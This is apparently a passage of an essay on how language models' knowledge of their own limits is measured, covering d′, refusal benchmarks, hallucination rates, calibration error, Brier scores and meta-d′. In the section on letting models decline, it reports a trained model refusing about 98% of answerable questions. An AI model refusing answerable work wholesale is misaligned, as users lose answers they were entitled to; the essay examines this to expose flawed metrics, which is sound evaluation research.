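Second-order d′ removes the reward for a constant answer, but it doesn't show how the model tells known questions from unknown ones. The model could be relying on signs that a question is hard for anyone, such as a mention of an obscure person. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 60 of 100 hard ones, and says "yes" to every easy question and "no" to every hard one. Its hit rate is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and its false-alarm rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. That gives a d′ of 1.1, higher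 than any model in the study achieved on TriviaQA, even though the model used no information about its own knowledge.

Park and colleagues recognise difficulty as a confound. They repeated their tests on other datasets and in other languages, which helps rule out shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But this doesn't remove the difficulty confound, because a question about an obscure person looks hard in any dataset or language.

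The researchers also tried to rule out the possibility that a model answers "yes" because the names in a question are familiar. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, then trained its self-reports on TriviaQA only. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and the researchers conclude that its self-reports draw on its internal states.

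The other published figures make this result hard to accept. After the training, the model answered 51.09% of the questions about invented events correctly. Always saying "no" would therefore have given a raw alignment of 48.91%, and the model's actual raw alignment was 48.97%. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model said "yes" to fewer than one question in a thousand. It would then have said "no" even about most of the facts it had just learned, and the d′ would depend on very few answers. Familiarity could also still have helped the model, because teaching it half the questions made those questions familiar.

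### Letting the model decline

Many tests let models decline to answer instead of asking them whether they know the answer, and treat each answer or refusal as a judgement about the model's own knowledge. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the experimenter doesn't learn what the model would have answered to the questions it declined. If the experimenter assumes the model didn't know the answer to any of those questions, every refusal counts as correct, and a model that declines every question appears to have perfect self-knowledge.

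Asking the question again without the option to decline solves this. Park and colleagues did so in a further test, which gave credit for a question only if three things agreed: whether the model's direct answer was right, whether it claimed to know, and whether it answered when told it could say "I don't know". After training, agreement in Qwen2.5 3B rose from 29% to 60%. Strategies that require no self-knowledge can score well on this measure too. A model that always claims to know and always answers gets a score equal to its accuracy, and one that always claims not to know and always declines gets 100% minus its accuracy. After training, only the 3B model beat the higher of these two baselines. The 1.5B model scored 46% against a baseline of 58%, and the 7B model scored 55% against 61%.

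Another approach is to fix the classes in advance by mixing ordinary questions with ones that nobody can answer, such as whether time would stop if everything in the universe stopped moving. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) used such a benchmark in *Know More, Know Clearer* to compare training methods on Qwen2.5-7B. In the prompt, they invited the model to say that the answer was unknown. The table shows four of the six versions they tested. Balanced accuracy, d′ and the last row are calculated from their results, with an attempt at an answerable question counted as a hit.

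| Version | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined | Right decisions overall | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.60% | 66.86% | 60.4% | 62% | 0.63 |
| Know What | 2.05% | 98.16% | 31.5% | 50% | 0.04 |
| GRPO | 21.18% | 94.57% | 43.7% | 58% | 0.80 |
| CDKC | 63.37% | 79.07% | 68.2% | 71% | 1.15 |
| Always answering | 100% | 0% | 69% | 50% | 0 |

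Know What is an existing method that trains a model on labels showing whether its answers were correct. It produced the highest refusal rate on unanswerable questions, 98.16%, but the model also refused 97.95% of the answerable ones. A test with only unanswerable questions would have ranked it first. Its d′, which measures how well refusals separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, was close to zero, so the model barely distinguished between the two.

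Chen and colleagues claim that their method, CDKC, improved the model's decisions. Its d′ and balanced accuracy support that claim, but their headline measure doesn't. The overall scores imply that about 69% of the questions were answerable, so a model that always answered would have decided correctly 69% of the time, slightly more often than CDKC. That model would also have scored higher than CDKC (82% versus 73%) on the researchers' "cognitive balance score", an F1 score for the decision to answer.

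Fixing the classes in advance creates a further problem because a model may not be able to answer every answerable question. The original model answered 32% of them correctly. Suppose a model with that accuracy had perfect self-knowledge and attempted only the questions it would get right. It would decline every unanswerable question, but the benchmark would count its refusals on the other 68% of answerable questions as mistakes. Its overall score would be 53%, below the original model's 60%. Recognizing that a question has no known answer is useful, but it depends more on knowledge of physics or philosophy than on self-knowledge.

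The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. With Know What, the model's accuracy on answerable questions was 29%, although it supposedly attempted only 2% of them. Both figures can describe the same replies only if some replies counted as refusals but were still marked correct. Chen and colleagues' examples include a reply from the GRPO version that gives a number of airline passengers and then adds that the answer is unknown.

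### What the hallucination rate divides by

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has no unanswerable questions. Its first version had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer earns one point, an incorrect answer loses one, and partially correct or unattempted answers score zero. The net score is the total, scaled to run from −100 to 100.

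The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it shrinks as the model learns more. Suppose models X and Y are tested on the same 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 24 |
| Declined | 8 | 36 |
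| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 24% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 13% | 38% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 40% |
| Net score | 68 | 16 |

X has the worse hallucination rate but gives half as many wrong answers. A company choosing a chatbot for questions like these should look at the share of all questions answered wrongly, because it shows how often customers will get false information. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs the share of given answers that are wrong. The hallucination rate describes what happens when the model doesn't have the right answer, so it is useful to a developer trying to reduce guessing, or to someone whose questions will mostly be beyond the model. That person might do better with Y, if each model's hallucination rate stayed the same on harder questions.

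The current leader closely resembles model X. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

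Small models can do so well on hallucination rate because it is a false-alarm rate without a matching hit rate. An attempt counts as a "yes", and the negative cases are the questions the model didn't get right. The positive cases are the questions it got right, all of which it attempted, so the hit rate is 100% by construction. The metric therefore doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered, and a model that declines everything has a hallucination rate of zero.

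The rankings of real models have reversed in the same way as those of X and Y. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues place it among the models with "higher reliability". Grok 4's rates were 39% and 64%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and Grok to about 39%, so Haiku misled users less often. But among the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok's, so users had slightly less reason to believe an answer from Haiku.

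The hallucination rate can also exaggerate a change between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 22% to 24%, and the net score stayed level.

Metrics with the same name can measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's rate first as 4.2% and then as 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Readers can't compare OpenAI's figures with Artificial Analysis's without knowing which questions each test used and the denominator of each rate.

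The net score avoids the shrinking denominator, but it mostly measures knowledge. Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67, and it would still have scored about 58 if it had given a wrong answer to every question it declined or got partly right, so knowing when to hold back contributed at most nine points. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models in 2025.

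### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is rebalancing, which means testing each model on equal numbers of questions it gets right and wrong. Always saying "yes" then scores 50% for every model. Rebalancing needs a large supply of questions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed only 7% of the TriviaQA questions and would have to answer more than 7,000 to produce 500 failures. Different models also end up answering different questions, and the questions a strong model misses may be much stranger than those a weak one misses.

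Rebalancing also changes what the results imply about real use. Of the questions Claude claimed to know in Park and colleagues' test, it got only 4% wrong. On a balanced set, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, that figure would be 38%. Of the questions it said it didn't know, it had answered 82% correctly, but on a balanced set that would fall to 25%. A user whose questions resemble TriviaQA should expect the original figures. The balanced figures apply only if the model gets half of the user's questions wrong.

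Balanced accuracy gives the same expected score as rebalancing but keeps every question. However, it weights errors on the rarer class more heavily, by an amount that depends on the model. For Claude, one unjustified "yes" lowers the score as much as about 14 unjustified "no" answers, because it got about 14 questions right for each one it got wrong. For GPT 5.2, the ratio is about six to one. Few users would choose these weights or want them to vary by model.

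d′ sets costs aside and estimates how well the model could separate the cases at any threshold. This can change a ranking. In Chen and colleagues' results, the original model has a higher balanced accuracy than the GRPO version (62% against 58%) but a lower d′ (0.63 against 0.80). The GRPO version separates the questions better, if the formula's assumption of equal spread holds, but it declines far too often. A developer who can adjust the model's threshold should prefer it. Someone who has to use the model as it is should not.

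When an evaluation is meant to inform a decision, the evaluator can state the costs in advance and add them up. Suppose a company uses a model's answer whenever the model claims to know, and otherwise pays a person to answer. Based on Park and colleagues' figures, 100 questions would lead to about 18 referrals and 3.6 wrong answers with Claude, and 3.7 referrals and 6.5 wrong answers with Gemini. Gemini would be cheaper only if a wrong answer costs less than about five referrals, but it can be the better choice despite having the lowest d′ of the three models.

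The prompt also needs to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, answering raises the expected score when the probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% with the one-point penalty in *AA-Omniscience* and 90% with a nine-point penalty. An instruction to answer only when confident could mean either. Under the *AA-Omniscience* rules, a model that declines a question it has a 70% chance of getting right scores an average of 0.4 points less than if it had answered, even though it may have estimated that chance perfectly.

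## When does a good calibration score show that a model knows its limits?

Telling a model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure works only if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration scores measure this, but even a perfect score doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The score also depends on the answer format. GPT-4o's calibration error on the same questions fell from 45 percentage points to less than four when it could choose from four options instead of answering in its own words.

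### Calibration error and the constant forecast

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, typically ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

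A model that gets 80% of questions right and always states 80% confidence has an ECE of zero, because all its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

A second model also gets 80% right, but it states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. This is worse than the first model's ECE, even though the second model's stated confidence is enough to identify every mistake. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of models to argue that ECE "rewards the wrong model".

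The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the model's overall accuracy, a. It is high when different confidence levels go with different success rates. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on how many answers are right. It is also the Brier score of a constant forecast that always states the model's average accuracy, so it provides a baseline for a skill score:

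skill score = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

A skill score of 0 means that the model's confidence is no better than the constant forecast, and 1 means it is perfect.

| | Always states 80% | States 95% when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.074 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.54 |

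ECE and the skill score therefore rank the two models in opposite order. Which ranking is more useful depends partly on how people use the models' confidence estimates. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, answers are worth using only when confidence is at least 75%. Someone following this rule would use only the second model's right answers and gain 0.8 points per question, compared with 0.2 from the first model. But if a wrong answer loses only one point, the threshold is 50%. The same person would then use every answer from both models, including the second model's overconfident mistakes, and gain 0.6 points per question either way.

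A developer with enough marked answers could fix this by replacing 95% with 100% and 60% with 0%. No such correction can help the first model, because all its answers would get the same new number. But corrections may not work under new conditions. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied a form of confidence based on the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. They fitted corrections with one prompt and applied them to the same answers with another. Brier scores were on average 0.05 to 0.15 worse than with corrections fitted to the second prompt.

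The same experiments show how much ECE can miss. Kim and Kang found that this probability was usually too low when measured after the question alone, and too high when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer. Average ECE was almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308, but the second measurement was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.757 compared with 0.568.

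A Brier score should also be compared with the score of a constant forecast at the same accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.6 as the best-calibrated model it tested, with a Brier score of 0.103. One human tester scored 0.105 with 70.5% accuracy. A constant forecast of 70.5% would have scored 0.208, so the human's skill score, the proportional improvement over that forecast, was about 0.50. Claude's skill score was higher only if its accuracy was below about 71%. If it got 80% right, for example, its skill score was 0.36, and its better Brier score came from answering more questions correctly.

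### What lucky guesses do to the scores

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions, guesses the rest at random and states 80% confidence on average. With two options, half the guesses are right, so its accuracy is 60% + 20% = 80% and it looks well calibrated. With four options, its accuracy is 70% and it looks overconfident by 10 points. Without options, its guesses are almost never right, so its accuracy is about 60% and it looks overconfident by about 20 points. Its knowledge and average confidence are the same in all three cases.

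Guessing also limits AUROC, even if the model can tell exactly when it is guessing. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting half of those right, it has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The model can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so it gives them the same confidence. A randomly chosen right answer has a 75% chance (60/80) of being one the model knew, in which case it has higher confidence than any wrong answer. Otherwise it is a lucky guess, which ties with the wrong answer and counts half. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. In general, if a model knows a share k of the answers and its accuracy is a, the limit is ½ + k/(2a).

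| Format | Accuracy | Overconfidence if it states 80% | Highest AUROC | Highest skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 80% | 0 points | 0.875 | 0.38 |
| Four options | 70% | 10 points | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Open answers | 60% | 20 points | 1 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the model reports 100% confidence on questions it can answer without guessing, and the exact chance of guessing correctly, 50% or 25%, on the others. The model's ECE would then be zero in every format.

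The limit is lower for weaker models. A model that knows only 20% of the answers can't exceed an AUROC of 0.67 with two options or 0.75 with four. An AUROC of 0.65 on two-option questions could therefore mean nearly perfect self-monitoring for that model but poor self-monitoring for one that knows 60%. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) raises the same concern about multiple-choice tests for people, where guessing affects low performers more than high performers. The next section covers efficiency measures that psychologists have developed to try to correct for this.

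Few guesses are completely random. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of being right, so it should report 50% confidence. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions whose answers are supposed to be unknowable. On these, the models tended to report 25% confidence, the rate for random guessing, even though they were right much more often.

### Where the claim that models know what they know came from

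The best-known positive result on calibration comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly base models, by showing each one questions with lettered options and recording the probability it gave to each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including difficult logic questions.

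The result depended on showing the model the answer options, which the researchers call "crucial". Without them, a model has to divide its probability among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Options also make calibration possible without any knowledge, since a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated. The larger models did more than spread probability evenly, because they were also more accurate.

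Kadavath and colleagues recognised that a model choosing among options only has to judge which is most likely. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Newer models have a similar weakness. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test that pools the options from several questions into one list and removes some of the right answers. Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered 87% to 100% of the questions whose right answers had been removed.

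The researchers also asked models to answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples in the prompt, these judgements were poorly calibrated, and the probability of "true" was usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, but AUROC improved much less. The examples may have shown the model how often such answers are right, which would help it choose a suitable average confidence but not tell right answers from wrong ones. The largest model's judgements still contained some information about individual answers, since those it judged more likely true than false were right far more often than its answers in general.

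In a third set of experiments, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia questions, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 50%. Once the training included that test and two other tasks, its AUROC on the test rose to 0.853 and its Brier score fell to 0.108.

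The "mostly" in the title is therefore accurate. The models were well calibrated when they were shown the answer options, judged their own open answers fairly well after seeing examples, and learned to predict their success on familiar kinds of questions. These results don't show that a chatbot's stated 90% confidence can be trusted when it answers an open question. Kadavath and colleagues found that further training as an assistant made the letter probabilities look badly miscalibrated, although a single adjustment to their spread largely fixed this on three evaluations.

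### The same questions with and without options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave six models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, first as open questions and then with four options. GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options. In both formats, the models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows four of the models. The third column is calculated by assuming that each model knew only the answers it got right in the open format and guessed the rest.

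| Model | Right, open | Right with four options, if guessing the rest | Right with four options | ECE, open | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 51% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 40% | 65% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 31% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 29% | 44% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

Calibration improved in every model with options, as the arithmetic predicts. Chhikara concludes that options improve the alignment of confidence by providing "external constraints", but the figures suggest that the models' confidence hardly changed. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so GPT-4o's average was at most 80% on open questions. It was probably close to that, because Chhikara describes the overconfidence on these questions as systematic. With options, the average was between 70% and 77%. Accuracy rose by 38 points,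 while confidence probably fell by 10 points or less. GPT-4o looked well calibrated mainly because its accuracy rose to the level of confidence it already stated.

Random guessing explains only 16 of the 38 points GPT-4o gained and 24 of the 39 points Llama 3 8B gained. The models must have recognised some answers they couldn't recall, or ruled out some of the wrong options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents another way that options help. Models sometimes calculated a wrong value but still got the right answer by choosing the nearest option, occasionally after stating that their result was not on the list.

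Recognising an answer is a real ability, so not all of the extra points are artefacts. But good calibration on questions with answer options shows at most that a model knows the limits of what it can recognise. Chatbot users usually give no options, so they depend on what the model can recall.

Kim and Kang provide a partial check with more recent models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They asked five open-weight models the questions from two multiple-choice datasets, both with four options and in an open format. Accuracy averaged 83% with options. In the open format, it averaged 49% on these datasets and a third one. Guessing on the remaining questions with four options would raise that to about 62%, so the options again appear to have added more than guessing can explain. Across all the open questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 91% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong,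 and their ECE averaged 0.433. Kim and Kang don't report the ECE of stated confidence with options, but if average confidence stayed between 81% and 91%, it would have been within about eight points of average accuracy.

On open questions, these models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The limit for these questions is 1, so lucky guesses can't explain why the score was so low.

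Stronger models are also overconfident on open questions. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from different languages and cultures, reports an ECE of 0.341 for GPT-5.2, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. Most models were right on only 20% to 50% of the answers they gave with more than 90% confidence. *MSQA* describes GPT-5.2 as reasonably calibrated, but this is true only compared with the other models. The benchmark has no multiple-choice version, so these figures don't separate the effect of the open format from the effect of question difficulty.

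*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that calibration was worst on multiple-choice questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.426. The ECE was 0.276 on true/false questions and was also lower on long written answers. Differences in chance accuracy predict the gap between multiple-choice and true/false questions, but not the gap between multiple-choice questions and long written answers. The study found no clear effect of changing the number of options, but it always put the right answer last, so a preference for certain positions could have hidden an effect.

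*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that adding options improved the calibration of models with fewer than a billion parameters. Their accuracy fell, but their confidence fell faster. The study calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities instead of asking them for a number. If a model has to divide its probability among the options, each new option tends to reduce the share of the one it chooses. Stated confidence doesn't have this constraint, and it barely moved in Chhikara's experiment. The arithmetic for a constant 80% therefore fits stated confidence better than confidence based on probabilities.

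Open questions also need a person or program to decide which answers are right. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. The answers and their stated confidence were the same, so the models looked about 10 points more overconfident. Cacioli had to revise a result because the grading program had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly by failing to find the right answer inside a longer sentence. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. After correction, this relationship weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other.

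### The hard–easy effect in people

Psychologists had similar disputes about people. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers and state their confidence on a scale from 50%, for a pure guess, to 100%. They tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that language models became more overconfident as the task became harder.

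The confidence scale itself can produce much of this effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that because the scale runs from 50% to 100%, someone who gets half the questions right or fewer can't appear underconfident on average, and someone who gets them all right can't appear overconfident. A person who marked the scale at random would state 75% on average, and so would appear overconfident on question sets where their accuracy was below 75% and underconfident where it was above. In real experiments, the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence also happens at about 75% accuracy.

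A calibration score also depends on how the questions were chosen. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argued that people learn from everyday experience how reliable their clues are, while test writers choose unusually difficult or misleading questions. On 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, 80 German students got 52.9% right with an average confidence of 66.7%. The students also compared the populations of every pair of cities in a random sample of 25 large West German cities, and there the overconfidence disappeared, as the researchers had predicted. Of the answers given with 100% confidence, 90.8% were right in the city set, compared with 72.4% in the general-knowledge set.

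The wording of the confidence question also changed the result. When the researchers asked the same students how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly, their estimates were off by about one on average. On the city questions, where their confidence in individual answers was realistic, the students underestimated their score by about nine in every 50.

Critics replied that the random samples were too easy to reveal overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the published experiments and found that the difference in overconfidence between random and selected questions was larger than difficulty could explain. The hard–easy effect almost disappeared when they corrected for the ends of the scale and for the use of accuracy in calculating the overconfidence score. However, Harvey (1997) had concluded that some overconfidence remained even with representative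 questions.

Language-model benchmarks often use deliberately difficult questions, so overconfidence on them may not carry over to the questions people usually ask. Choosing difficult questions can also affect AUROC. Across 16 experiments with two-option questions, Koriat (2018) found that people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones only on questions that most people got right. The pattern reversed on questions that most people got wrong. If models show the same pattern, a benchmark with many such questions could push AUROC below 0.5, even for a model whose confidence predicts correctness on ordinary questions.

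## Do the confidence scale and the statistical measure change which model ranks highest?

Researchers usually ask models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and can score the ratings with any of several statistics. In a test of 13 confidence scales, the scores varied considerably, but the same model ranked first on every scale. In a study of 224,000 answers, however, changing the statistic moved one model from last, or tied for last, to first.

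### Round numbers and the 0–100 scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on 1,000 four-option questions on academic subjects, 1,319 maths problems and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number. The ends of the scale always meant no confidence and absolute certainty, but their numerical values varied.

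On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct. Round numbers were still overrepresented on unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 values are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of each model's ratings. Some models also gave ratings outside this scale, and 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were well outside it.

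The main score was metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to measure how much of the information behind a model's answers also goes into its confidence ratings. A score of 1 means that all of it does.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
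| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

Every model scored higher on the 0–20 confidence scale than on the 0–100 scale, and Dai and Wang recommend the shorter one. But the models ranked in the same order on all five scales from 0–5 to 0–100, and on unusual ranges such as 0–73. The order changed only when they raised the lower bound to 20, 40 or 60, and only among the middle-ranked models. On the 60–100 scale, Qwen3-235B fell from third place to fifth.

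The scale matters more when someone compares results from separate studies. Qwen3-235B scored lower than Maverick on every scale, but its 0.84 on the 0–20 scale is higher than Maverick's 0.82 on the 0–100 scale, so a ranking that combined those two results would put the models in the wrong order.

Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang converted each rating to a position between 0 and 1 on its scale and counted it as high confidence if it was above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second analysis. A rating of 95 is above 0.9 on the 0–100 scale, but on the 60–100 scale its position is only 0.875. A model that kept stating 95 would therefore be reclassified from high to low confidence without changing its behaviour. On the 0–10 scale, only a rating of 10 counts as high. AUROC needs no threshold, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale. They report calibration error for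 the 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100 scales. It was also lowest on 0–20, which gives their recommendation some independent support.

The AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Of every 1,000 answers, Gemini rated 684 at 100, and about 540 of those (79%) were right. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so about 240 of the other 316 (76%) were right too. Because these two rates are so close, Gemini's AUROC could be at most 0.57, even if its lower ratings put right and wrong answers in perfect order. The separate figures for the three datasets would allow at most about 0.65 on any of them. Unless Dai and Wang calculated AUROC from something other than the stated ratings, at least one of these numbers is wrong. GPT-5.2's gain of 0.03 from the shorter scale is too small to rely on until someone has explained the discrepancy.

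### What an ideal observer's confidence looks like

The efficiency score comes from research on human perception, where people often choose between two answers and then rate their confidence. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, so it is more confident the further the evidence is from the threshold between the two answers.

Even an ideal observer can't perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because the evidence sometimes points strongly to the wrong answer. It separates them better when its sensitivity, d′, is higher. Under the equal-variance model, an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 1 answers 69% of cases correctly, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80, and with a d′ of 3, they are 93% and 0.90. All three observers use their evidence perfectly, so the differences in AUROC come entirely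 from how hard they find the task.

Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. The researcher looks at how a model's confidence ratings differ between right and wrong answers, and finds the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern. The efficiency score, also called the M-ratio, compares this with the model's actual d′, calculated from its answers alone:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose model P has a d′ of 2 and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.73. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.5 to produce that AUROC, so P's ratio is 0.75. Model Q has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66, the highest possible at that d′, so its ratio is 1. P ranks first on AUROC because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, but Q ranks first on the ratio because its confidence separates them as well as its lower d′ allows.

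Servajean and Servajean found a reversal of this kind in real data, but only when both the model and the task differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio when judging the tone of sentences than Mistral Medium had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures broadly agreed. In one task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the other models, which could have inflated its AUROC. But GPT-5 also had the highest ratio, though not by a decisive margin.

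*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures, including the ratio meta-d′/d′, on data from people in two-choice perception experiments. Making a picture easier to see should not change someone's metacognitive ability, but average AUROC was 2.3 standard deviations higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest. The ratio was 0.2 standard deviations lower, so it corrects for difficulty fairly well but slightly too much. The difference meta-d′ − d′ was 0.6 standard deviations lower, a larger overcorrection.

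The ratio has other weaknesses. It becomes unstable when d′ is small, and Rahnev recommends tasks where d′ is above 1. It tends to rise when people give higher confidence ratings overall. Mixing easy and hard items can inflate it, which is a concern for language-model benchmarks because they usually contain both. A person's ratio also varies from day to day, with a test–retest reliability of only 0.42 even when each day's estimate used 400 trials. Rahnev nevertheless found no clearly better measure and considers the ratio a good default for two-choice tasks, preferably alongside other measures.

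### The same answers scored in two ways

Cacioli reversed the comparison between models by changing the statistical measure between versions 1 and 2 of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions without answer options, at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Cacioli measured confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, so the models did not have to use a rating scale.

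Version 1 used the M-ratio. Version 2 replaced it with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, which asks how much uncertainty about an answer's correctness disappears once the confidence is known:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. It is highest, at 1 bit, when half the answers are right, and zero when all of them are. I is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing the confidence. For example, one participant in an experiment that Dayan analysed was right on 855 of 998 trials, so H was 0.593 bits. The participant was right on 415 of 420 trials with high confidence and 440 of 578 with low confidence. Knowing the confidence reduced the average uncertainty to 0.499 bits, a reduction of 0.094 bits, or 16%.

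The table shows version 2's results for TriviaQA, the larger of its two sets of questions, at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Accuracy as graded | AUROC | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 0.855 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 42.8% | 0.839 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 0.276 |
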